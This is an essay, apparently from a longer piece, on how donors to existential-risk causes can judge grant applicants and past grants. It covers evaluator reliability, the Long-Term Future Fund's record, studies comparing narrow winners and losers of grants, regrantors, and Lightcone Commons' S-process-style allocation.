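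Existential-risk donors can't assume they do even this well. Citations measure whether other scientists used a piece of work, which is at least related to what the NIH wants. But a heavily cited paper on AI might reduce the risk of catastrophe, increase it or have no effect on it.

### What another opinion is worth

A high score usually comes partly from real quality and partly from luck, such as getting a reviewer who happens to like the applicant's topic. To remove the expected luck, the donor multiplies the score's distance from the average by the evaluator's reliability. If Marta scores ten points above the average applicant and the evaluator's reliability is 0.2, the best estimate of her quality is only two points above average.

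Using more evaluators helps because their errors tend to cancel out. If one evaluator has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent evaluators has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For four evaluators with reliability 0.2, this is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. If their scores for Marta averaged ten points above the mean, the best estimate of her quality would be five points above it. Fewer applicants will average that high, because several evaluators would have to overrate them instead of one.

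The table assumes that each evaluation takes two hours at $75 an hour. Its third column shows how much of the possible benefit a donor gets by choosing the highest scorers, where 0 per cent is the result of choosing at random and 100 per cent is the result of knowing everyone's true quality.

| Evaluators | Reliability | Share of the possible benefit | Best estimate for a score ten points above average | Cost per applicant |
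|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 45% | 2 points | $150 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 58% | 3.3 points | $300 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 71% | 5 points | $600 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 87% | 7.5 points | $1,800 |

A donor with one weak evaluator gets almost half of what they would get with perfect knowledge. Adding three more evaluators raises that share by 26 percentage points, and adding another eight raises it by only 16 more.

Whether four evaluators are worth the money depends on how much applicants differ in value. Suppose a fund has $9.1 million, receives 878 applications and accepts 30 per cent. Using four evaluators instead of one would add about $395,000 to its costs, or 4.3 per cent of the budget. If the standard deviation in applicants' value is half the average, the people chosen by four evaluators would be about 12 per cent better than those chosen by one, which would justify the expense. If applicants differed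 only a fifth as much, the people chosen would be about 3 per cent better, and the fund would do better to spend the money on grants.

These formulas assume that quality follows a bell curve and that evaluators make independent mistakes. If one applicant is worth a hundred others, the average quality of those chosen matters less than whether that person is among them. Evaluators who learned the field from the same people may also share the same mistakes. If four evaluators all wrongly believed that sewage testing was useless, they would all turn Marta down, and their agreement would be measured as reliability. Adding more evaluators who shared that belief wouldn't remove the error.

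### Finding the hours

The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 grants from 878 applications from March 2022 to March 2023. Asya Bergal, who gave these figures as she stepped down as the fund's chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it hadn't stayed fast and reliable as it grew. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. One applicant emailed twice in four months without a reply.

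Bergal thought the fund's structure was part of the problem. Its managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on it alongside other jobs, and some spent less. She had replaced three application rounds a year with rolling applications. She believed this had brought in good grants that other funders would have missed, but it also gave the busy managers constant deadlines. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders had been major donors, then brought more applications and left less money in the field, which made each decision harder.

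If eight managers each worked five hours a week for 48 weeks, they would have 1,920 hours for 878 applications. That is about two hours and ten minutes per application, including emails and meetings, so it isn't surprising that they rarely did detailed calculations. One manager guessed that they made explicit estimates of costs and benefits for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Another usually compared an applicant with his idea of a grant that was only just worth making.

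By default, one manager investigated each application and Bergal, the chair, took a second look. This takes less work than a second full evaluation, but it isn't an independent opinion if the chair starts from her colleague's summary. When Bergal didn't trust a summary, she felt she had to read the whole application herself, so hiring weaker managers had sometimes given her more work. They would reject grants she thought were really good, or miss a reason a grant might be bad.

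The former manager who found new organisations slow to assess disagreed with her about hiring, and wanted the fund to look for people with more time and less expertise, because busy experts relied on their personal networks and tended to overlook promising strangers. The Norwegian results give this view some support, since thorough reviews were associated with slightly less disagreement and expert reviews with more. But they measure agreement, not accuracy, and an expert who disagrees with everyone else about a dangerous project may be the only one who is right.

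In the example above, the fund could also have four managers each spend about half an hour on an application instead of having one spend two hours. Even if rushing cut each manager's reliability from 0.2 to 0.06, the average of their four ratings would be as reliable as one careful reading. Four quick readings are therefore probably better than one slow one for ordinary applications, but worse for a project that might do harm, because someone may need two uninterrupted hours to notice the danger.

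Slow decisions can drive away good applicants. A fund that takes 29 days to reply will lose an applicant whose job offer expires in two weeks, while an applicant with no other options can wait. Extra evaluations could therefore help the fund rank applicants more accurately but, by delaying every answer, leave it with fewer good ones.

At some point, further assessment isn't worth the time. Biocompare describes a recommendation that the NIH use a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the grants are drawn at random from the rest. An existential-risk fund would also have to remove potentially harmful projects. It might then have 60 applicants it couldn't confidently rank and enough money for 30. Drawing lots would take minutes, and because the winners and losers would be equally promising on average, the fund could later compare them to find out what difference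 its grants had made.

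## How funded individuals turned out

Existential-risk funders have rarely, if ever, had such a comparison group. Most of what donors know about earlier grants comes from someone looking back at the recipients and judging how they did.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere rated 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He asked whether each grant had achieved its purpose, or something similarly valuable if the recipient had changed plans. To find out, he searched briefly for each recipient on Google and on two forums where people in the field publish. By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

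| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants in the fifth row all went well too, the figure is 74 per cent. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the share of the money that went to those 11 grants.

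He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he might have a conflict of interest. He reached no verdict on these or the six he could learn little about, which together make up nearly half of the $998,650 in the two groups. The people a reviewer knows personally may be better or worse than average, so leaving them out could bias the results in either direction.

Sempere followed up some grants that had no public record of results and found that several recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Others may have produced nothing. He had at first been inclined to treat a missing record as a sign of failure. If someone spent a six-month stipend reading about biosecurity and then took a government job, an online search would probably find no trace of the grant, whether or not it had changed her career.

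The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which probably matters more than the number of views.

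Sempere relied largely on the organiser's account to evaluate a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. The organiser said the money had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became self-supporting. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but noted that it was difficult to evaluate for someone who doesn't speak Russian.

Recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better than the rest. This fits with giving long stipends to people with a record of independent work, but selecting people this way also favours those who could afford to work unpaid first. Sempere told a reader that individuals had done better than organisations. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two, but the sample included too few organisations to provide strong evidence.

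Readers also disagreed about what a good success rate would be. Sempere found his figure intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be right for a fund that makes risky bets. One reader wondered whether so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The ratings can't settle this because they don't show how much each grant achieved; a grant that did a hundred times as much good as any other would still count as one of the 23.

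Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private, although he showed them to some of the fund's managers. He thought a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. Keeping them private was considerate, but it means other people can't check his ratings.

### What funders say about their own grants

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair, Asya Bergal, named seven public grantees that stood out to her as great. Three are people: Miles, mathematical researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and AI safety academic David Krueger. Two are projects: AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Two are organisations: Manifold Markets, which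 runs a website where people bet on future events, and SERI MATS, which began as a training programme linked to Stanford and became MATS Research.

Bergal offered the list as examples of good grants, not as a measure of the fund's success rate. The fund made 263 grants in one 12-month period alone. Even a fund that chose at random might have seven successes after that many grants.

ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, also counts Manifold among its standout successes. It backed the company in its first grant round, in late 2021. If both funders took full credit for Manifold, donors who added up their records would count the same achievement twice.

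ACX Grants supports everything from AI safety to deworming drugs, so only part of its record concerns existential risk. But Alexander has followed up his grantees more openly than most funders do. For *ACX Grants Project Updates* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), he asked them to rate their progress out of ten, where five meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Alexander thought they might have been too modest when they applied, or might now be exaggerating to look good. The projects might also have gone better than anyone expected, since the FTX Future Fund had given several grantees much larger grants.

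Sempere was one of these grantees, and his search engine for forecasting questions scored eight out of ten. The project's own 2025 update reported that its new dashboards hadn't become popular and that maintenance had been costly, and suggested that a rival service might be a better choice.

That update comes from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, in which Alexander added his own comments to the grantees' reports. Six of the first 24 grantees listed hadn't sent a new report. Five of those six had published ratings from 2022, averaging 6.4, compared with 6.7 for the grantees who did report and had a published rating. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that people failed to report because their projects were failing. One of the six seems to have started a PhD, and another had a forecasting wiki that was no longer very active.

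In 2022, one team gave itself ten out of ten for software to check clinical trial designs. After GPT-4 came out, the team dropped the project and moved into AI safety research. A donor who had paid for the software would probably be disappointed, but one who had backed the people and worried about AI might consider the grant one of the best in the round.

Alexander also tried to value the whole programme, which had cost about $3 million over two rounds. He estimated that the start-ups it had funded were worth about $50 million, of which an early investor might have owned 5 per cent, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to such companies, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He called this a sanity check, and it can't be more than that, because Manifold alone accounted for $22 million of the start-ups' value and had struggled to find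 revenue, and nobody has shown that the charitable grants did as well as the companies.

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, unproven start-ups. Good writers also did well, though he admitted that this conclusion suited him as a blogger. If he is right about credentials, donors may face a trade-off between likely success and need, because an applicant with a Yale degree and past work at Google can usually find money elsewhere. He wasn't sure the trade-off was real, since his best example of such a grantee had seemed to need more funding.

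Other programmes have published less. Manifund has reviewed its own grants, including the one to Timaeus. Emergent Ventures doesn't seem to have published a comparable review. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*, Emergent Ventures asks applicants for a short plan, basic biography and a rough budget, and Cowen decides after consulting informal advisers. This is quick for applicants but may leave little written record to compare with the results.

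### Outside evaluation of the fund

Giving What We Can assessed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and recommended it as a top-rated fund. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to spend more. Giving What We Can also knew of no clearly better option for donors concerned about global catastrophic risks.

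This judgement was mainly about how the fund chose grants, not what recipients later achieved. Each evaluation that year took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. The researchers had some conflicts of interest, no direct expertise in the field, and limited access to information, partly because the fund hadn't been set up with evaluation in mind. They thought the fund should record more of its reasons for making grants, and record them better. Without those reasons, a later reviewer can't compare what a grantee did with what the manager had hoped for.

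Caleb Parikh wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If so, donors can use that record mainly to judge grants that he or Habryka make elsewhere. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators and grantmakers in the area, but only one, a nuclear policy fund run by Longview Philanthropy, was available and ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.

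### Comparing winners with near winners

None of these reviewers could see how the same people would have done without a grant. This matters because a fund's success rate can rise while its impact falls. Suppose that three years after 100 people received stipends, 60 are doing useful research. If 45 of them would have been doing it anyway, the stipends made the difference for 15. Suppose the fund then gets better at spotting talent, and 80 of its next 100 recipients succeed. If 75 of them would have succeeded without help, the stipends made the difference for only five.

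ACX Grants helped a graduate student pay for a long round of interviews for professorships. He got a job at a top university and now leads AI safety research there. He may not have got the job without the grant, but someone top universities want to interview might have found another way to pay for the trips.

Science funders can better estimate a grant's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. Reviewers' scores are so noisy that which side of the threshold these applicants fall on is largely luck. If the two groups are otherwise alike, later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

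Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used the funding threshold to study all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This implies that similar scientists without the grant published about 14 papers in that time. A simpler comparison of winners and losers that didn't use the threshold also found an effect of about one paper.

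Jacob and Lefgren explain this result by saying that scientists who lose an NIH grant often find money elsewhere. The comparison is therefore partly between two groups of funded scientists, and it doesn't show that $1.7 million of research produces one paper. Having money instead of none could have a much larger effect.

Someone like Marta has fewer alternatives, so a stipend may change what she does far more than an NIH grant changes a professor's output.

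Results from other countries are also modest. Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers its recipients published but not their quality. A Dutch programme for applied research had no measurable effect.

The method is hard to use on small awards to individuals. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* examines postdoctoral fellowships and finds significant limitations in the method. A threshold is useful only if the funder follows it. If staff often fund a promising applicant from just below the threshold because of something they learned about her, the people on either side are no longer alike.

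A donor also learns nothing directly from this method about the best applicants, because they score far above the threshold and have no near-identical counterparts among the rejected. If a few people produce most of the value, a fund could be worth supporting even if its borderline grants achieve almost nothing.

### Later money and narrow losers

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of €180,000. The paper found no evidence that the winners got this extra money because the first grant had enabled them to achieve more. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards.

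The Dutch results are a problem for existential-risk donors, who often treat later funding as a sign that a grant worked. Alexander thought the most important result of his first round might have been the money its grantees later raised from others, because it exceeded what he had given. But if an early grant works mainly as an endorsement, it may only move money from one researcher to another who is equally good. A large second grant is therefore weak evidence that the first one improved anyone's research, although the Dutch results don't show that money moved this way for Timaeus or any other existential-risk grantee.

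*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared roughly 1,200 junior scientists whose NIH applications fell just above or just below the funding threshold. A narrow loss raised the chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. But the narrow losers who stayed did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, about 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

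Survivorship could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the weakest losers gave up, the remaining ones would look better even if rejection had improved nobody. Suppose the two groups began equally able, an eighth of the losers left, and those who left would have published as many papers as the others but no highly cited ones. The share of highly cited papers among those who stayed would then rise from 13.3 per cent to 15.2 per cent (13.3/0.875). Even under this extreme assumption, survivorship would account for only about two-thirds of the gap.

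Wang and his co-authors made a similar check by removing the weakest performers from the winners until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. The losers still did better. The test is demanding because it assumes that everyone who left would have been among the weakest. Survivorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the test can't show why the remaining losers improved. They may have worked harder after losing, chosen better problems, or found better collaborators.

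A donor shouldn't conclude that rejection is good for applicants. The scientists who narrowly missed funding were already trained, and many could keep their posts while they tried again. Someone denied a first stipend may have to take an unrelated job within weeks, and a funder that studied only those who persisted would miss this.

### The record a funder would need

A better evaluation would start before anyone received money. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. They didn't make formal forecasts, partly because agreeing on precise questions took too long. As a quicker method, one manager suggested forecasting whether a named outsider would rate the grant at least seven out of ten after 12 months.

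A funder can score such forecasts by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A manager who gives a grant an 80 per cent chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so a manager whose average is higher than that would have done better to say 50 per cent for every grant.

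Each manager should forecast what the applicant will do with the grant and what she will do without it. The funder can later check the first forecast for people it funded and the second for people it turned down. The fund's managers had asked whether to back applicants everyone quite likes or those one manager loves, and recording each manager's scores separately would also help answer that question.

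The funder would then have to follow rejected applicants as closely as successful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, which leaves 612 people to follow. Alexander wrote that many of them had great ideas he couldn't fund for reasons such as lack of money, a conflict of interest or too little time to evaluate them properly. Those people would make a much better comparison group than applicants with hopeless plans.

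Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a funder's emails, and if the successful ones reply more often than the rest, the comparison with funded people can be reversed. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 people with stipends succeed. Suppose that 45 of 100 similar people who were turned down also succeed. If all 45 reply but only half of the other 55 do, the success rate among those who reply is about 62 per cent, and the stipends appear to have done slight harm. The funder could reduce this problem by asking for permission to follow up when people first apply, paying them to respond, and searching public records for everyone in both groups.

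Finally, people who don't know who received money should rate the results. They could read a short account of what each applicant did over three years that doesn't mention funders. In a field this small, a rater will sometimes recognise the person and remember the grant. The funder can ask raters to say when this happens, then check whether the conclusions change without those ratings. It should also choose raters who disagree about which research matters, because hiding who was funded doesn't remove a rater's prejudice against a whole subject.

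Smaller effects take more people to detect. If the true success rates are *p* with a grant and *q* without one, each group needs about 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For rates of 60 and 45 per cent, that is about 170 people in each group, or 340 in total. Having two raters each spend an hour on every person would cost $51,000 at $75 an hour, about 0.6 per cent of the $9.1 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its busy year to March 2023.

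Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A fund that drew lots each year to choose 30 of 60 borderline applicants would need nearly six years to reach 170 funded and 170 unfunded applicants, and another three to see how the last of them turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted only about nine years. Three funds of that size that pooled their applicants could have an answer in about five years. Some of the groundwork for a common pool exists, because the Lightcone Commons platform has already imported almost all of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications from people who agreed to share them.

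## Relying on references, regrantors and panels

Until funders keep records like that, most will continue to rely on the judgement of people who already know the candidates. A donor can ask Marta's old supervisor for a reference, give a budget to a regrantor who knows the field, or follow the advice of a panel of evaluators.

### References

A supervisor who worked with Marta for two years has seen what her four-page plan can't show: how long she persists with a method that isn't working, whether she reports results that embarrass her, and whether she finishes a paper once the interesting part is over. These habits matter a lot in a year of unsupervised research.

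A referee may not mention an applicant's faults, because the applicant chose him and he may want to work with her again. Her competitors might know more about her faults, but they worry that criticism will look like an attempt to take her funding. One charity worker believes that senior staff at many animal welfare organisations knew about persistent sexual harassment by certain people several years before the major funders did. They guess that people who work on global catastrophic risks are somewhat more candid. But where one funder dominates a field, an organisation has an extra reason to hide its problems, since all its staff could lose their jobs if it makes a bad impression.

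Suppose 30 per cent of applicants are strong, and polite referees praise 95 per cent of the strong ones and 80 per cent of the rest. Praise then raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 30 per cent to only 34 per cent, while a lukewarm reference lowers it to about 10 per cent. If franker referees praised 90 per cent of strong applicants and 30 per cent of the others, praise would raise the chance to 56 per cent. An evaluator who has only polite references should pay most attention to the rare lukewarm one.

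Specific questions make it harder for a referee to be merely polite. An evaluator could ask the supervisor where Marta ranks among the last ten people he supervised, or whether he would pay her stipend out of his own research budget. The evaluator could also call someone Marta didn't name. That may turn up real problems, but also false rumours, which Marta can't answer if nobody tells her about them. Another referee adds little information if he formed his opinion by talking to the first.

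Referees will probably be franker if few people can read their comments. Oliver Habryka's launch post for his funding platform, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), says evaluators can restrict a sensitive assessment to people they choose. This protects the source, but a funder outside the group may then back someone without seeing the warning about them. Applicants have less privacy, because funders and evaluators on the platform can read all applications by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*.

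*A donor's biggest decision* tells donors to be especially careful with recommendations from friends, since most people would do their own research before buying a car a friend recommended. Yet the anonymous donor who wrote it found many of their best donations through professional grantmakers who liked a project but couldn't fund it, for instance because it was urgent or they had a conflict of interest. Such referrals are unusually helpful because they also explain why the project still needs money.

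### Regrantors

A regrantor's grant is better evidence of belief in an applicant than a referee's praise. The referee gives up nothing by praising her, but a regrantor who gives her $15,000 has $15,000 less for everyone else. Regrantors can also act on what they know without persuading a committee.

A large group of regrantors may also know far more people than a committee does. Suppose there are 10,000 potential applicants, and each regrantor or committee member knows 200 of them, picked at random. The chance that someone on a six-person committee knows a given applicant is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11 per cent. With 100 regrantors it is 87 per cent. But if everyone's 200 acquaintances belong to the same circle of 1,000 people, the committee knows about 7 per cent of potential applicants and the 100 regrantors still know only 10 per cent. A donor who wants to find unknown people should therefore choose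 regrantors who move in different circles, even if that means fewer regrantors.

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting on a large scale in 2022. It gave some people budgets to spend and asked others to recommend grants. A reader of *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* had heard a rumour that there were 100 to 200 such people. The fund's recipients included several ACX grantees.

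In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund stopped paying. Grantees still waiting for money lost it, and those who had already received some risked having FTX's creditors demand it back. The regrantors had decided separately, but all their money came from the same source, so a grantee backed by two of them was no safer than a grantee backed by one. The aftermath also left at least one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund overwhelmingly busy just as applications rose.

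Existential-risk funding may still depend too much on one industry. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied to AI. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes Tallinn as one of the largest shareholders in the AI company Anthropic. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that funding might be worth much less if that happened. That may be true for the field as a whole, but someone halfway through a stipend would still need the money.

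Manifund's regranting programme works with much smaller sums. It had 16 regrantors in mid-2023 and at first struggled to get them to spend their budgets. Someone at Manifund reportedly said that people readily volunteered but were slower to make grants. One reader of Bergal's reflections suggested asking a regrantor with a $100,000 budget for a $2,000 deposit and returning it once they had given away half the budget. One regrantor preferred shorter deadlines, or a shared pot that others could spend first.

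Regrantors can be slow because they have to look for people to fund, while the Long-Term Future Fund's managers always had applications waiting. Bergal thought regrantors had the more attractive job, since they could choose when to work and make only the grants that most excited them. She considered turning her fund into a group of regrantors, which would have been easier on the managers, but she expected it would then miss a number of good grants to people who had simply applied.

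Dispersed budgets can also waste money. *A donor's biggest decision* points out that people sometimes bring a project to an amateur donor because more sophisticated donors have already seen its flaws. The more money amateurs control, the more of these projects will get funded. Harmful projects are also more likely to get funded, since they need only one regrantor's approval. Regrantors could avoid much of this danger by consulting one another about potentially harmful work, while still making ordinary grants alone.

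Nobody has shown how much money regrantors waste. Manifund's early grant to Timaeus is a good example of what they can find, but Manifund chose the example after seeing how well it turned out. To compare regrantors with a committee, a donor would have to give both the same amount of money and follow all their grantees, including the unsuccessful ones.

### The S-process

An ordinary panel averages its members' scores, which favours applicants whom everyone quite likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (short for "simulation process") instead gives each evaluator a share of the money to direct. It is so named because funders can simulate the results of following different evaluators before they decide (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2025 twelve evaluators took part, three of them anonymously, and the fund's recommendations averaged nearly $2.9 million per evaluator.

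Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each level of funding for an applicant. For example, she might think that Marta's first $60,000 would do a lot of good because it would pay her living costs, but that another $40,000 for equipment would do half as much good per dollar. A computer program then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money, each using her own estimates to decide where it goes next.

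Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of this process. Suppose two funders, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 and $300,000 to give. Two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, have read applications from a training course, a policy institute and Marta.

Each evaluator starts by ranking the applicants as if no one else were funding them. Ruth would give the first $150,000 to Marta and the rest to the course, while Omar would give the first $90,000 to Marta and the rest to the institute.

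Next, the funders decide whose advice to follow. Ana wants to give $300,000 on Ruth's advice and $300,000 on Omar's. Ben trusts only Omar, so he gives his $300,000 on Omar's advice. Ruth therefore directs $300,000 and Omar directs $600,000.

Finally, the evaluators split shared costs in proportion to the money they direct. They both want Marta to get at least $90,000, so Ruth contributes $30,000 of it and Omar $60,000. Only Ruth wants Marta to get the next $60,000, so she covers all of it.

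| Applicant | Through Ruth | Through Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | $90,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Training course | $210,000 | $0 | $210,000 |
| Policy institute | $0 | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

If Ana followed only Ruth, Marta would still get $150,000, but the course would get $480,000 and the institute $270,000. If several evaluators like an applicant, the applicant's funding doesn't depend much on which of them the funders trust. An applicant with one enthusiastic supporter can also do very well, but only if that supporter has money to direct.

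The split is meant to stop funders from waiting for one another. Lightcone Commons argues that donors, unlike investors who want to be first into a good company, want to be last into a good charity, because they can spend their money on something else if others fund it. Omar could still cheat by leaving Marta off his list. If he did, Ruth would pay the whole $150,000, and $60,000 would move from the course to the institute, Omar's favourite. The other evaluators and the funders can see his list by default, so they might notice if he often praised people without funding them. Lightcone Commons admits that the rule isn't perfect but considers it good enough.

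No evaluator or funder can veto anyone else's grant. This protects unusual ideas from a cautious majority, but it also means that Omar could only argue against the training course, even if he knew it was dangerous. Lightcone can refuse to handle a particular payment, though a funder may be able to send the money directly.

### Lightcone Commons in practice

Habryka expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The offers on his provisional list came to about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in the same amount, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Caleb Parikh also runs, offered about $2 million each. Two smaller donors made up the rest.

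On top of their grants, funders pay 3 per cent to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators whose advice they follow. In the example, Ana and Ben grant $900,000, so they would pay $27,000 to the platform, $6,000 to Ruth and $12,000 to Omar, or $45,000 in total. Large funders pay lower rates.

The fee may be good value for busy donors. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator should spend about ten hours choosing whom to follow, compared with about 50 hours to pick projects directly. On a gift of $100,000, the evaluators' 2 per cent fee is $2,000 for the 40 hours saved, or $50 an hour. On $1 million it is $500 an hour, and the donor might do better to hire someone.

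The fee rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not their grants succeed. Someone who directed $2 million would earn $40,000 for a first round that Habryka thinks takes at least 60 to 80 hours. Evaluators who want to be paid again have a reason to choose well, but funders usually can't tell for years whether they did. Until then, evaluators can earn more by writing persuasively and agreeing with the funders.

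Applications for the first round closed on August 23, and Habryka planned to announce recommendations by October 23. By mid-November the funders had settled the grants and Lightcone Commons had published a report on them. Later rounds are due every three months, and Habryka hopes to make them monthly in 2027.

Some applicants can't wait that long, so a funder can also give someone a budget for immediate grants. The platform calls these people direct grantors. Suppose one of them sends Marta $10,000 in the first week. If the next round allocates her $25,000, $10,000 of that refills the grantor's budget and Marta receives the other $15,000. If the round allocates her nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

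This system lets a regrantor make a risky grant quickly and then pass the cost to a larger group. But it refills his budget only when he picks people the evaluators already like, not when he backs someone they can't appreciate. Over several rounds he would learn to predict their taste, and the donor would lose much of the variety that regrantors are supposed to bring. Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose grants turn out to be highly impactful, and to refund part of the cost of near misses. Those refunds would help if funders don't rely on the same evaluators to judge which grants were impactful.

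### Why outsiders lose out

The former manager who wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to hire people with more time also worried about its reliance on personal networks. Fund managers often deferred to other people's opinions of applicants. The fund easily found candidates within effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice promising people outside them. The manager left to deal with the fallout from FTX and decided not to return, partly because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

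Panels can have the same problem. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier Lightcone programme, chose about five evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Of the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed when he launched Lightcone Commons, two had managed the Long-Term Future Fund and two others came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At least two of the seven had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Funders can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally selects the rest.

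Even a fair evaluator will tend to favour people she knows, because she can judge them more accurately. Suppose her scores have a reliability of 0.5 for acquaintances and 0.2 for strangers. Quality has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of ten points. She funds anyone she estimates, after adjusting for reliability as before, to be at least ten points above average. An acquaintance then needs a score 20 points above average, while a stranger needs one 50 points above. About 8 per cent of acquaintances and only 1.3 per cent of strangers would get a grant, although 16 per cent of each group actually meet her standard.

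In reality, acquaintances may also be better on average, since someone who has spent years in the field has shown she cares about it, and that would justify some of the preference. But the example shows that a fund could give acquaintances six times the success rate even if they were no better than other applicants and the fund had no wish to help friends.

Open applications don't solve this by themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted applications from anyone, but its former manager thought it missed outsiders. Evaluators have to spend enough time on a stranger's application to make up for not knowing her. If four independent evaluators assessed each stranger instead of one, strangers would do as well as acquaintances, at an extra cost of $450 for each stranger.

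Evaluators on the large panels have little time to investigate each applicant. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, they were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reports that he worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant. He thought that relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. Favouring familiar names is one of the easiest such rules to apply.

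Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside the subjects they know. They can spend more time on each application they read, but an outsider with an unusual project might get no evaluator's attention. Lightcone's staff read every application first and rate it from one to five stars. One reader asked how much the staff's criteria would influence where the money goes. They could influence it quite a lot if evaluators mostly open the five-star applications.

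A fund can look for signs of excessive insularity in its own record by comparing strangers who only just got a grant with acquaintances who only just got one. If the strangers did much better, the fund had probably held them to too high a standard. Comparing all strangers with all acquaintances would be less informative, because a few brilliant acquaintances could raise their group's average even if the fund had also funded many mediocre ones.

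### Friends and colleagues

The people best placed to judge Marta may also be her friends, former bosses or collaborators. They may want to help her, or worry that a negative assessment would strain the relationship. An evaluator who shares her research interests has a less obvious conflict of interest, because her success would make his own work look more important.

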